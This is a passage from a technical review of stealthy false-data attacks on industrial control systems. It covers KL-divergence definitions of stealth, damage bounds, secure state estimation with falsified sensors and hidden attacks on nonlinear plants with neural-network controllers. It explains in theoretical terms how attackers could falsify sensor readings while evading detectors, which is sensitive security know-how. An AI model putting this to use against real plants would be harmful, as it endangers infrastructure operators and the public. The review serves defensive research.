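The monitor in the example is given the true value, but in a plant it has to estimate that value, often from the same sensor that is biased. Suppose a tank has a single gauge, and a Kalman filter (the predict-and-correct estimator) moves its estimate halfway towards each new reading. When the gauge starts to read slightly high, the bias appears in the residual at the first step, but the estimate then moves towards the false reading, so the shift in the residual halves at every step. For a bias of 0.1 standard deviations of the gauge's error, the total divergence is only about 0.003 and the best possible gap stays near 0.03, however long the record, because a small real rise in the water level would produce nearly the same readings.

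Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, apply this to filter design. Among all constant biases that do a given amount of harm, they look for the one with the smallest divergence, then choose the filter's correction strength to make that divergence as large as possible. When the attack starts, the ordinary Kalman filter is best, whichever sensors are under attack. For the next step and the long run, the best choice depends on the plant, and they find good ones by approximation. They demonstrate the method on a thermal system.

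If the tank has two more gauges with genuine readings, the detector can compare the biased gauge with their average. The filter cannot absorb this difference, so the evidence keeps growing, and after 1,000 polls the best gap is at least 0.80. A limit on detection applies to a particular set of data, and a detector that receives more sensors or a longer history usually has a higher limit. A network's limit likewise depends on the length of its input, which is ten time steps for the water-plant autoencoder described earlier. In the known-value example above, no network that judges ten readings at a time could get a gap above 0.13 on any one window, though a second program that combined its scores over many windows could do better.

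### Two meanings of ε-stealthy

The literature uses the term "ε-stealthy" for two different properties. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) considers detectors that keep their probability of missing the attack below a fixed level. As such a detector receives more data, it can lower its false-alarm probability, typically exponentially. An attack is ε-stealthy if no such detector can achieve an exponential rate greater than ε. This is possible only if the KL divergence per time step settles at ε or less. For ergodic attacks, whose long-run averages settle down, that condition is also sufficient.

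Khazraei and Pajic instead call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector achieves a gap above ε at any time. An attack meets this definition if the KL divergence of the whole record never exceeds log(1/(1 − ε²)), which is the Bretagnolle-Huber limit solved for KL. Their earlier paper, *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022), states the same definition as a requirement that no detector bring the sum of the miss and false-alarm probabilities below 1 − ε.

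The constant bias in the table shows how much the two definitions differ. Its divergence per step is 0.005, so it is ε-stealthy in the sense of Bai and colleagues with ε = 0.005. Yet in the long run, the defender can cut the false-alarm probability by a factor of roughly 150 with every further 1,000 readings, and detection is practically certain after 10,000 readings (14 hours at one every 5 seconds). In the sense of Khazraei and Pajic, the same bias is not ε-stealthy for any ε below 1. For example, the best gap exceeds an ε of 0.1 at the seventh reading. The bias on the tank's only gauge, by contrast, meets their condition with ε of about 0.06.

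Khazraei and Pajic therefore describe their notion as the stronger one, since the other allows the divergence to grow in proportion to time until the defender finds the attack. A defender can use the per-step definition mainly to estimate how long detection will take, and the all-time definition to judge whether detection will ever become reliable. The two values of ε are not comparable, because the per-step ε is a rate of evidence and can be any positive number, while the all-time ε is a difference between two probabilities. The definitions agree only under strict stealth, where the divergence is zero and no detector beats a random guess.

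### How much damage stealth allows

Bai and colleagues also prove how much an ε-stealthy attacker can degrade the state estimate. Their plant is linear with normally distributed noise, and a Kalman filter monitors it. The attacker replaces the commands to the actuators but does not tamper with the sensors. Bai and colleagues assume that the plant has no invariant zeros, which excludes the hidden attacks of the previous section.

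They measure damage by the average squared error in the predicted readings, in units of the normal variance of the residual. Suppose the plant has one sensor, and the attack multiplies the residual's variance by r. If the residuals remain independent and normally distributed, the divergence per step is

½(r − 1 − log r)

Bai and colleagues prove that, for a given divergence, no attack can raise the variance more than one of this kind. Setting the expression equal to ε and solving for r therefore gives the most the error can rise, which is r − 1. With several sensors, the formula applies to each one with ε divided by the number of sensors, and the total cap is the sum of the individual caps.

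For ε = 0.005, r is about 1.15, so the error can grow by at most 15% of the residual's normal variance. For ε = 0.5, the cap is about 215%. For larger ε, r grows by 2 per unit of ε. For very small ε, the cap is proportional to the square root of ε, so an attacker who reduces ε from 0.005 to 0.00005 takes about a hundred times longer to detect but can still do about a tenth of the damage. Forcing an attacker to be stealthier therefore has diminishing returns, though the possible damage falls to zero at ε = 0.

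An attack can reach the cap if the plant is right-invertible, which roughly means that the actuators can produce any pattern in the sensor readings. For other plants, the cap may be higher than any real attack can achieve. Bai and colleagues also find that, in the worst case, an attacker who knows the plant's true state can do no more harm than one who knows only the plant's parameters and the controller's commands. Keeping the sensor readings confidential therefore does not lower the cap.

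The divergence per step has two parts, one from residuals whose distribution at a single moment is abnormal and one from residuals that have become correlated over time. A detector that checks only the size of each residual will miss the correlation.

The reassuring result at ε = 0 holds only if the sensors are genuine. Bai and Gupta (2014), in *On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor*, consider a plant with one state variable and one sensor, which the attacker controls. The attacker can send false readings that have exactly the same distribution as normal ones but don't reflect what the plant is doing. No detector that relies on these readings alone can reveal the attack, even though it makes the estimate of the plant's state worse. In a stable plant the error stays finite, but it can be larger than if the operator ignored the sensor. In an unstable plant it has no upper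 limit. Physical watermarking, described earlier, guards against this kind of attack by giving the monitor additional data.

Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, analyse the trade-off with power spectra, which show how much a signal varies at each frequency. They assume a stable linear plant with one state variable and an attacker who adds a signal to its input. They calculate the exact minimum divergence per step for a given error in the plant's state, and the exact maximum error for a given divergence per step. They measure damage by how far the plant itself moves from its normal course, whereas Bai and colleagues measure the error of the estimate.

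In Fang and Zhu's formula, the divergence at each frequency depends on the ratio between the attacked and normal spectra of the readings, so defenders can use it to see how noise reduction or a better sensor would change the trade-off. Fang and Zhu also show that the worst-case attacker needs to know only the normal spectrum and how the plant's output responds to its input. An attacker can estimate both from recorded data, so keeping the plant's internal design secret gives little protection.

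### If the normal distribution is only approximately known

All these limits assume a detector that works with the true P. In practice, engineers calculate P from a model or estimate it from past data. The detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption. It fits a normal distribution to a recent window of Kalman-filter residuals, calculates the KL divergence from a precomputed reference distribution, and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds a threshold. If the reference is out of date, the divergence will be large even without an attack.

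Limited training data makes the constant bias harder to detect. Suppose a detector has to learn the sensor's normal average from 100 clean readings. The learned average has a typical error of 0.1 standard deviations, which is as large as the bias itself. A detector that compares the average of new readings with this learned average can never achieve a gap above 0.38, however many new readings it collects. With 1,000 clean readings and 1,000 new ones, the gap is about 0.74, compared with 0.89 if the normal average is known exactly. Collecting more new readings therefore only partly compensates for too little training data, and it does not correct for a normal average that has drifted since training.

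Some detectors need less knowledge of P. The algorithm in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) needs the matrix that describes how the plant moves under its controller, but its only requirements for the process noise are an upper bound on its size and the assumption that large disturbances are about as rare as in a normal distribution. It compares each new reading with a weighted average of the most recent ones and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The paper proves limits on false alarms and on missed attacks for finite amounts of data. The guarantee on false alarms covers attackers who act intermittently, and the one on missed attacks requires false data above a minimum size. In simulations, the algorithm performed about as well as an optimal cumulative-sum test.

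## How many falsified sensors an estimator can tolerate

After an alarm, operators still have to run the plant, so they need to know its true state. Resilient estimation tries to recover that state when an unknown subset of sensors is sending false readings. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out when this is possible for linear plants, and much of the later work builds on their result.

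Fawzi and colleagues leave out noise and assume that the attacker controls a fixed set of sensors and can replace their readings with any values at any time. The estimator knows the plant's model and commands, and it knows that the attacker controls at most s sensors, but not which ones. Tampering with a sensor's communication link counts as tampering with the sensor. Fawzi and colleagues justify the fixed set by pointing out that taking over a sensor is slow compared with the short stretch of data the estimator uses, and that an attacker is unlikely to give up a sensor after taking it over.

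### The condition for exact recovery

Suppose three meters measure a quantity whose true value is 10, and at most one of them is false. If they read 12, 10 and 10, the value must be 10, because a value of 12 would require two false meters. If the attacker may control two meters, readings of 12, 12 and 10 could come from a value of 10 with two false meters or from a value of 12 with one. The estimator can raise an alarm because the meters disagree, but it cannot determine the true value. An estimator designed for at most one false meter would return 12, even though the true value is 10.

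The general theorem is that an estimator can correct any s falsified sensors if and only if the plant stays observable after the removal of any 2s sensors. In other words, whichever 2s sensors one ignores, the rest must still determine the state over time. This property is called 2s-sparse observability. Fawzi and colleagues state it as a count of the sensors that respond to a difference z between two states:

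|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2s for every z ≠ 0

supp is the set of sensors with a non-zero entry, and T is the number of time steps (in this formula only, the superscript T does not mean a transpose). Observing the system for more than n steps, where n is the number of state variables, never increases the number of falsified sensors the estimator can tolerate.

To show that the condition is necessary, suppose two states differ in the readings of only 2s sensors. If half of those sensors report what the first state would produce and the other half report what the second would, either state could be the true one, with s sensors false, and no estimator can tell which. To show that the condition is sufficient, suppose two different states could each explain the same record with at most s false sensors. The two states then produce identical readings on all but at most 2s sensors.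 Removing those sensors would leave readings that do not determine the state, which contradicts the condition.

At least one sensor must remain after removing twice as many sensors as are falsified, so an estimator can never correct half or more of the sensors. The same limit applies to a trained estimator that has no other information about the state. Prior knowledge can help. Fawzi and colleagues mention that some states might be physically impossible, such as a negative tank level, but they do not pursue this.

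### The link to error-correcting codes

In an error-correcting code, any two valid messages differ in at least d symbols. A receiver can detect up to d − 1 wrong symbols, because so few changes cannot turn one valid message into another. It can correct the errors if fewer than d/2 symbols are wrong, because the damaged message is then still closer to the original than to any other valid one.

Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, apply this to plants by treating one sensor's whole record over the time window as one symbol. Each starting state then produces one valid list of symbols, and d is the smallest number of sensors whose records differ between two states. This is the same number as the security index of the whole plant. Once operators know the index, they also know how many false sensors they can detect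 and how many they can correct:

| Arrangement | Sensors | Index | Can detect up to | Can correct up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two meters on one quantity | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three meters on one quantity | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Five meters on one quantity | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pipe junction with three meters | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three rotating masses on flexible shafts | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Seven-sensor system with index 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

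At the pipe junction, one false flow reading raises an alarm, but the alarm doesn't show which of the three meters caused it. Mishra and colleagues point out that the coding argument does not depend on linearity, so the same limits hold for noise-free nonlinear plants, with a corresponding definition of sparse observability.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear plants reach the maximum, just under half the sensors. "Almost all" means that filling A and C with random numbers would practically always produce such a plant. Real plants, however, have many zeros in A and C. In the 300-bus grid of Liu and colleagues, where altering ten of the 1,122 meters was usually enough, the index for a single set of readings is at most 10. An estimator that uses one set at a time can therefore guarantee to correct at most four falsified meters, compared with 560 if the grid reached the maximum.

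Designers can sometimes increase the number of falsified sensors an estimator can tolerate without adding sensors. Suppose a local controller has secure wiring to the plant, while the control centre receives its readings over vulnerable links. The local controller changes how the plant moves, and therefore which sensors respond to each motion. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if the actuators can steer the whole state, the designer can choose a control law that reaches the maximum number and still set the speed of the plant's responses almost freely. Their proof only requires every sensor to respond slightly to every motion, and a slight response is of limited use when there is noise.

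### Finding the falsified sensors

The most direct algorithm looks for the smallest set of sensors whose falsification would explain the record. It first tests whether all sensors agree on one state, then leaves out each sensor in turn, then each pair, and so on. Fawzi and colleagues show that no method can correct more falsified sensors. However, the number of sets to test grows quickly. With 35 sensors, there are 52,360 sets of four and about 834 million sets of twelve. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, as is calculating the security index.

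Calculating how many falsified sensors a given plant can tolerate is also hard in general, because it can require checking every subset of sensors. If the plant's natural motions all grow or decay at different rates, though, it is enough to count the sensors that respond to each of the n motions.

A second approach minimizes a sum instead of a count. For each candidate state, the estimator combines each sensor's misfits over the window into one magnitude, then adds the magnitudes across sensors. Finding the state with the smallest total is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. For three identical meters at one moment, the answer is the median, so readings of 12, 10 and 10 give 10, whereas least squares would give 10.67.

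Minimizing the sum of the misfits can select the wrong state when minimizing the number of inconsistent readings selects the right one. Suppose the first meter shows five times the state and the other two show the state. At a state of 10, the genuine readings are 50, 10 and 10. If the first reading is falsified to 60, the state 10 leaves a total misfit of 10, and the state 12 leaves only 2 + 2 = 4. Minimizing the sum therefore selects 12, while minimizing the count selects 10, because one reading is inconsistent with 10 and two are inconsistent with 12. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the convex method corrects s sensors only if, for every difference between two states, any s sensors together account for less than half of the total response. Rescaling the first meter would fix this example, but with many state variables a meter may respond strongly to one and weakly to another, and one scale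 may not suit both.

One test used a random system with 25 state variables and 20 sensors, where the theoretical limit is nine false sensors. In 200 trials for each number of false sensors, the method always recovered the state within 15 steps when five or fewer were false. On a 14-bus test grid with 35 sensors, the method always succeeded with up to four false sensors and succeeded in more than 90% of trials with up to twelve.

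The simulations behind these figures chose both the false values and the affected sensors at random, whereas a deliberate attacker would choose the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also exempted the meter for one generator's rotor angle from tampering. The power readings depend only on differences between angles, so without that meter the readings no longer determine the state. By the 2s condition, this grid cannot tolerate one false sensor if the attacker may pick any of the 35.

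A third approach keeps the exact count but searches more efficiently. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) introduced a solver called Imhotep-SMT, with a proof that it finds the correct answer whenever there is one. The solver gives each sensor a yes-or-no variable for whether it is falsified. A logic program proposes a set of suspects, and a numerical program checks whether the other sensors' readings fit a single state. If they don't, the numerical program looks for a small group of those sensors whose readings conflict and adds the rule that at least one of them is falsified, and the logic program then proposes a new set.

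If three meters read 12, 10 and 10 and at most one is false, the search might start with the hypothesis that none is false. Meters 1 and 2 disagree, so at least one of them is false. The next hypothesis might be that meter 2 is false, but meters 1 and 3 also disagree, so at least one of those is false. Only meter 1 belongs to both pairs, so it is the false one, and the other two agree on 10. Contradictions that involve few meters help most, because each one rules out many sets of suspects at once.

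Mishra and colleagues compared this search with trying every subset, on systems with 50 state variables and up to 15 sensors, a third of them falsified. With 15 sensors, the logic-based search was about ten times faster. That comparison excludes the time spent running a Kalman filter on each of the 3,003 subsets, which they had already done for both methods. The search time is still exponential in the worst case. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the method to differentially flat systems, a class of nonlinear plants whose state one can compute directly from successive readings, under a matching 2s condition.

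*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the theorem to an attacker who also alters the commands to at most r actuators. The estimator can recover the state, possibly with a delay, if and only if it could do so after losing any 2s sensors and without knowing the true commands to any 2r actuators. Recovery still requires that the attacker control fewer than half of the sensors. No such general limit applies to actuators, and for some plants the estimator can recover the state even when the commands to all of them are false.

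### What noise changes

When measurements are noisy, even genuine meters never agree exactly, so a majority vote no longer works. Mishra and colleagues instead judge groups of sensors over a long time window. They assume an attacker who knows the plant and the noise statistics and has unlimited computing power, but cannot foresee future noise.

For m sensors of which s may be false, the algorithm runs a Kalman filter on every group of m − s sensors. It averages the squares and products of each group's residuals over the window and compares these averages with the values that noise alone would produce. It accepts the first group that passes. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them false, the group of three genuine sensors was the only one of the ten groups to pass.

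An accepted group may still contain false sensors, but it contains at least m − 2s genuine ones, and by the 2s condition these are enough to determine the state. If the estimate moved far from the true state, the residuals of those genuine sensors would grow and the group would fail the test. False data that pass the test can therefore do little harm on average.

Mishra and colleagues prove that, over a long enough window and with high probability, the average squared error is at most slightly larger than that of a Kalman filter running on the worst group of m − s genuine sensors. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker can make the false sensors report zero, which leaves only the others. The loss of accuracy can be small. For example, averaging three meters that each have a typical error of 0.1 gives a typical error of about 0.06 at a single moment, and averaging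 two gives about 0.07.

The guarantee is therefore no longer exact recovery, but a limit on the average error over a window. The estimate may be further off at particular moments, and an operator may have to act before the window is complete. The test also has to be stricter when some group of genuine sensors responds only weakly to part of the state. A stricter test needs more data, so two plants that both meet the 2s condition can need very different amounts of time to collect it.

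### Using the estimate for control

A resilient estimator is useful for control if it can feed its estimate to an ordinary controller that acts on the state. The estimator removes the false data, and the controller works as designed. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for fast control, a single controller reading the sensors directly could not tolerate more false sensors than this arrangement. If some controller can drive the state to zero despite arbitrary data on any s sensors, and can do so faster than every one of the plant's own motions would die away, then an estimator can also correct s false sensors.

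The proof compares two plants, one starting at zero and the other at a nonzero state x̄. If errors in s sensors are not correctable, some x̄ and some false data make both plants produce the same readings forever, so the controller sends both the same commands. The controller must keep the first plant at zero, so these commands have no effect, and the second plant moves as if it had no controller. Its state can shrink no faster than the plant's natural motions do, which contradicts the assumption that the controller makes it shrink faster.

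The condition on speed is necessary. If the state halves at every step on its own, it approaches zero even under a controller that ignores all sensors. This holds however many sensors are falsified, even if no estimator could correct a single false one. Safe operation of a stable plant may therefore not require full knowledge of the state.

The proof treats the controller as an arbitrary function of past readings, so it covers neural networks. No trained network can control a linear plant this fast while tolerating more falsified sensors than the best estimator does. Conversely, if the estimator recovers the state exactly, any trained network that acts on the state receives the same input as it would without an attack, and so performs just as well.

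The argument depends on an exact estimate of the state, which noise prevents. A linear controller multiplies an error in the estimate by fixed numbers, so a small error produces a small error in the command. A trained network's output may change a lot when its input changes slightly, unless someone has proved a bound on that change. Engineers also often train networks on raw readings, and to use such a network with the estimator, they would have to retrain it or give it readings recomputed from the estimated state.

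A safety monitor for a learned controller also depends on the estimate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned control of mobile phone networks, credits Pajic and colleagues with extending the recovery guarantee to noise and modelling error, but warns that the safety guarantee built on it, unlike the recovery guarantee, fails "discontinuously". A monitor can allow for a known error by stepping in early, say at a tank level of 290 cm when the limit is 300 cm. If the error grows from 9 cm to 11 cm, the estimate is only slightly worse, but the monitor can no longer guarantee that the tank will stay below its limit.

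### Open problems and strained assumptions

*Sparsity in control problems*, an October 2026 survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, describes the theory for estimators that process a window of past data as well established. The theory is much less complete for online estimators, which update their estimate from the current readings alone. Fawzi and colleagues had already asked for an estimator with a simple update rule, and the survey reports that two later designs do not perform satisfactorily when restricted to current readings.

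Much of the recent online work assumes that the attacker adds the same constant to a falsified sensor's reading at every step. Even then, if part of the plant's state stays constant, as the level in a closed tank does, the estimator cannot separate the false constants from the state using the readings alone, so it still has to assume that few sensors are false. One family of these methods has convergence proofs only for plants with periodic behaviour. Ballotta and colleagues also list noise in online estimation, nonlinear plants and false data that vary freely over time as open problems, and name learning-based methods as one possible approach to the last.

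The theorem also has conditions that many operating plants do not meet. The first is redundancy. An estimator can correct one false sensor only if every possible change in the state affects at least three sensors, and many tanks have only one gauge. Extra sensors help only if they respond to the part of the state that the fewest sensors cover, so a plant with hundreds of sensors may still be unable to correct a single false one.

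The second requirement is a correct model. The algorithms treat disagreement between the sensors and the model as evidence of tampering. If the model doesn't account for a worn valve or a new line in the grid, accurate readings may contradict it and the estimator may discard them. When engineers have to learn the model from data, even ample sensor redundancy may not protect the estimate.

The third is that compromising one sensor does not compromise others. Ballotta and colleagues justify assuming few false sensors by the plant's physical extent and the attacker's limited resources. That is reasonable if the attacker has to visit each device. But sensors often share a PLC, a network gateway or a supplier's software, and one break-in there can falsify all of them. An estimator that reads five gauges can in theory tolerate two false ones, but if all five are wired to the same PLC, it cannot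 tolerate a compromise of that PLC. Fawzi and colleagues suggested adapting their methods to the sets of sensors an attacker could capture in a given application. The number that matters to an operator is how many separate break-ins an attacker would need.

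## What is proved for nonlinear plants with learned controllers

Most of the theorems so far apply to linear plants, in which doubling an input doubles its effect. Real plants are roughly linear only near one operating point, and a trained controller may not be linear even there. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) require neither the plant nor the controller to be linear. They study when an attacker can move a nonlinear plant into an unsafe condition without triggering any detector, even if the controller is a neural network that turns camera images directly into commands. Khazraei and Pajic apply the same argument to nonlinear plants with ordinary sensors.

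### The plant, the controller and the attacker

The general model keeps the form of the linear one but allows curved responses:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

y(k) = h(x(k)) + v(k)

The functions f and h replace A, B and C. The noise terms w and v are again present and are normally distributed. The controller can be any rule that computes commands from the readings so far, with or without memory. In the camera version, commands add to the motion in fixed proportions, an image depends only on the state, and a second network estimates part of the state from the image for the detector. The detector can be any rule that uses the readings, and an attack counts as hidden if it is ε-stealthy in the all-time sense defined earlier.

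The attacker controls every sensor and knows f and h. In the strongest version, the attacker also knows the true state and the commands at every moment, but does not need to know the noise levels or which detector is running.

The result then depends on two conditions on the plant. Both concern two copies of the plant that start a small distance d apart and experience the same disturbances. The first, incremental exponential stability, requires that when each copy has its own working controller, the distance after k steps is at most κdλᵏ, where κ is a constant and λ is less than 1. The second, incremental instability, requires that when both copies receive the same commands, whatever their own sensors read, some arbitrarily small starting distances grow beyond any limit. A pendulum held upright meets both conditions. With its controller it returns to vertical, but two pendulums that receive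 the same torques soon lean at different angles.

Khazraei and Pajic prove that if both conditions hold, the attacker can move the plant as far as they like from its normal course while keeping the gap between the best detector's detection and false-alarm rates as small as they like. The theorem covers a learned controller whenever the controlled plant is incrementally stable and the controller's response to its readings has a bounded slope.

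### Why the readings look normal

In the proof, the false readings describe an imaginary copy of the plant whose initial state is a distance d from the real plant's. The controller keeps this copy steady, while the real plant receives commands computed for the copy and drifts away. The detector gets only the copy's readings, which resemble those of a normal plant after a small disturbance. The control room's estimate of the state also converges to what it would have been without an attack, so the display shows nothing unusual.

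The key inequality limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attacked and the normal record:

KL ≤ Kd²/(1 − λ²)

The constant K depends on κ, the noise, and how strongly the sensors and controller respond. The right-hand side does not depend on the length of the record or the distance the plant has moved. With the constant bias discussed earlier, 1,000 readings gave far more evidence than 100, but here more readings never raise the limit. Bai and colleagues found that an attacker who controls the actuators does less damage the stealthier they are, but in this setting a stealthier attacker only needs more time.

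The result requires noise. Less noise makes K larger, so better sensors weaken the attacker's guarantee. Without any noise, false readings would in theory always be detectable, as they are in a linear plant whose starting state is known.

### How fast the plant diverges and how fast it settles

How unstable a plant is without control determines how much harm a hidden attack can do. If the distance between the real plant and the copy grows by 1% per step, it takes 695 steps to grow a thousandfold, or 58 minutes at one step every 5 seconds. At 10% per step, it takes 73 steps, or 6 minutes. Faster growth leaves operators less time to compare the display with a trusted measurement. It also strengthens the attacker's guarantee. In the camera version, the guarantee holds only while the unattacked plant stays within a certain range despite ordinary noise, and a shorter attack leaves less time for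 noise to push the plant out of that range.

Fast settling, which engineers normally want from a controller, helps the attacker hide. If Kd² is 0.001, the inequality limits the best detector's gap to about 4% for a loop that halves disturbances at every step (λ = 0.5). For slower loops, the limit rises to 7% at λ = 0.9 and 22% at λ = 0.99.

The inequality gives only an upper limit, so the divergence itself need not depend on λ in the same way. If the attacker knows the state exactly and random disturbances act on the plant, the chain rule for divergence gives a limit that does not involve λ. After the first step, the copy follows the same law as an unattacked plant, so all the evidence comes from the starting distance. Tuning a controller to settle slowly would therefore not expose this attacker.

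Settling speed matters more when the attacker's knowledge is imperfect, a case in which nonlinear plants differ from linear ones. In a linear plant, effects add, so a normal motion plus a hidden offset satisfies the equations exactly under any stabilizing linear controller. In a nonlinear plant, the effect of the same offset depends on the state. For example, gravity pulls a leaning pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle, not the angle itself. An attacker who misjudges the state gets this effect slightly wrong, and the errors disturb the false record at every step. A controller that settles quickly suppresses these disturbances as it does any others.

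Khazraei and colleagues express this as a condition under which the hidden attack exists:

L₁ + L₃‖B‖ < c₃/c₄

L₁ measures how much the plant's response varies over the range of states involved, and L₃ measures the same for the trained controller. ‖B‖ is the strength of the commands, and c₃/c₄ is larger for a loop that settles faster. L₁ is zero for a linear plant and L₃ is zero for a linear controller, so the condition holds automatically when both are linear. A linear plant with a neural controller still has to meet the condition, because the network is nonlinear.

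L₃ is defined only if the slope of the controller's response changes gradually. It is undefined for networks of ReLU units, a common type whose slope changes abruptly. Another theorem in the same paper requires only a bounded slope and a stable loop, but its ε may be larger. If ε is close to 1, the theorem guarantees the attacker almost nothing.

### What the attacker has to know and control

An attacker who knows the state exactly can make ε as small as they like. If the attacker has only an estimate, ε depends on the size of the error, and if the error is large there may be no useful guarantee. Khazraei and Pajic consider estimates made from the plant's own genuine readings and from separate sensors that the attacker has installed. More noise in the plant makes the attack harder to detect, but it also degrades an estimate made from the plant's own readings, a drawback that separate sensors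 avoid.

When an attacker knows only the plant's equations, the theorem's conditions become harder to meet as the intended damage grows, so the theorem may cover a small deviation but not a large one. This does not happen for a linear plant, because the attacker does not need to know its state. Keeping live readings confidential can therefore help protect a strongly nonlinear plant, but does little for a nearly linear one.

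Secret test signals do not help if commands add to the plant's motion, as in the camera version, because an attacker who knows the state does not need to know the commands. The false readings still contain the plant's response to the test signal, as they did in the linear case.

The attacker also has to make the other sensors agree with the false camera images, and the general theorems assume the attacker controls all sensors. For linear plants, the attacker only needs to control the sensors that respond to one unstable natural motion, so a defender can block the attack by protecting at least one sensor that responds to each such motion. The papers give no such rule for nonlinear plants.

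Khazraei and colleagues think that physical tricks in front of the camera may not work, so the attacker would have to change the images in the camera's software or on the way to the controller. The theorem assumes that an image exactly matching the false state exists, and does not consider how to make one. In practice, an altered image might contain wrong shadows or traces of editing. The detector in the theorem receives only the position estimate from the image, so the theorem does not cover detectors that check the image itself for these faults.

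### The simulated plants

The three papers test five small benchmark systems in simulation. Only two of them have learned controllers.

| Plant | Controller | Detectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum seen by a camera | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning on images and angular speed | Chi-squared | Rod reaches unsafe angles |
| Car at 25 m/s seen through a dashboard camera | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning on images and heading | Chi-squared and cumulative-sum, 5% false alarms | Car drifts to one side; alarm rate does not change in 1,000 runs |
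| Pendulum with ordinary sensors | Conventional feedback | Chi-squared | Rod falls; residuals look the same as before |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Conventional feedback | Chi-squared and cumulative-sum, 0.2% false alarms | Pole falls; detection depends on the attacker's knowledge |
| Drone hovering at 10 m | Conventional feedback | Chi-squared and cumulative-sum, 0.2% false alarms | Drone drifts 20 m sideways in 50 seconds |

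The cart-pole experiments, with 5,000 runs per setting, show the effect of the attacker's knowledge most clearly. The attack was harder to detect when the error in the attacker's state estimate was at most 0.05, while an error of 0.5 could expose it. Khazraei and Pajic also tried an attack based on a linear approximation of the cart-pole. When the pole was 23 degrees from vertical, the cumulative-sum detector's alarm rate was about ten times its normal rate, but still only about 2% at a given moment. The nonlinearity exposed the attack late, when the pole was already far from upright.

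The numbers in the camera paper do not fully support its claim that the examples meet the theorem's conditions. For the pendulum, the paper's limit on L₁, c₃/c₄, is 0.057. The plant's curvature constant is 0.33 and its normal range is 0.2, so L₁ is at least 0.066, which exceeds the limit even before the controller's term is added. The constant 0.33 is the largest value for any angle. A smaller constant for angles near upright might satisfy the condition, but the paper does not calculate one.

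For the car, the paper gives L₃‖B‖ as 0.0106, well below its limit of 0.032. But the printed factors, L₃ = 0.0532 and ‖B‖ = 0.556, multiply to about 0.030, which only just meets the condition. The value 0.556 is also printed for the pendulum, so it may be a copying error. The car's speed and dimensions give a ‖B‖ of about 0.18, which meets the condition comfortably.

The paper also gives the probability that the unattacked plant stays within its normal range as almost one. The evidence is about 100 runs in which the plant never left that range, which could also happen if the true probability of leaving it were 2%.

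These problems do not affect the proofs, and the simulated attacks succeeded. But the simulations tested only two standard detectors, neither of which was learned. The claim that no detector could do better depends on the theorem, so it is unproven for the pendulum as printed.

### Plants that are stable without control

Much of the equipment in infrastructure is stable without a controller, unlike inverted pendulums and hovering drones, which fall when their controllers stop. For example, a tank whose outflow rises with its level settles by itself. Some chemical reactors are exceptions because they produce heat faster as they get hotter.

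If the plant is stable without control, the hidden offset dies away, as it does in a linear plant, and the proof no longer yields a harmful attack. The plant may still be vulnerable, because the theorems give sufficient conditions for an attack, not necessary ones. Khazraei and colleagues write that stability without control can be proved to provide security, but they omit the proof.

Later papers by Khazraei and Pajic also leave open whether a damaging hidden attack on a linear plant requires the plant to be unstable. Their 2022 paper calls instability necessary and sufficient. Their 2023 paper calls it sufficient, but not necessary and sufficient, when the noise is normally distributed, and cites a necessary-and-sufficient result for bounded noise.

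Other work on linear plants bounds the damage, but only from attacks that stay hidden from a particular detector. According to *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017), an attacker can cause arbitrarily large errors without raising the alarm rate if the plant is unstable without control. If the plant is stable without control, the errors stay within a bounded region with a probability that the analyst chooses. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) derives a similar region for attacks that keep the residual within its permitted limits.

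Bounded errors can still be large. Suppose a hidden attack can push a tank's level by at most 1 cm per step. If the tank keeps 90% of any deviation from one step to the next, the total deviation cannot exceed 10 cm. If it keeps 99%, the limit is 100 cm, which may be enough to make the tank overflow. Stability may therefore give little protection to slow plants, which are common in infrastructure.

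None of these papers gives a limit on the damage for a stable nonlinear plant with a learned controller. They also do not cover plants that are stable near their operating point but unstable further away, where a moderate deviation could turn into a runaway.

Some plants lie on the border between stable and unstable. The simulated car is one, because a small error in heading makes it drift sideways at a steady rate, not exponentially. Engineers call a component that accumulates its input an integrator. A tank with a fixed outflow is also an integrator, since its level accumulates the inflow.

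*On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (Hassan and Sandberg, 2025) proves that, in linear loops with integrators and a certain class of controllers, a falsification can grow without limit while the controller's output changes only by a bounded amount. With more integrators in the chain, faster-growing falsifications can remain hidden. An operator who watches only a valve command might see a small, steady change while the real level keeps moving.

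This result concerns a detector that monitors only the controller's output. Hassan and Sandberg call an attack "ε-stealthy" if it keeps the change in that signal within a limit, which differs from the two meanings discussed earlier. A monitor that also checks whether the reported level matches the measured flows could detect an attack that this detector misses.

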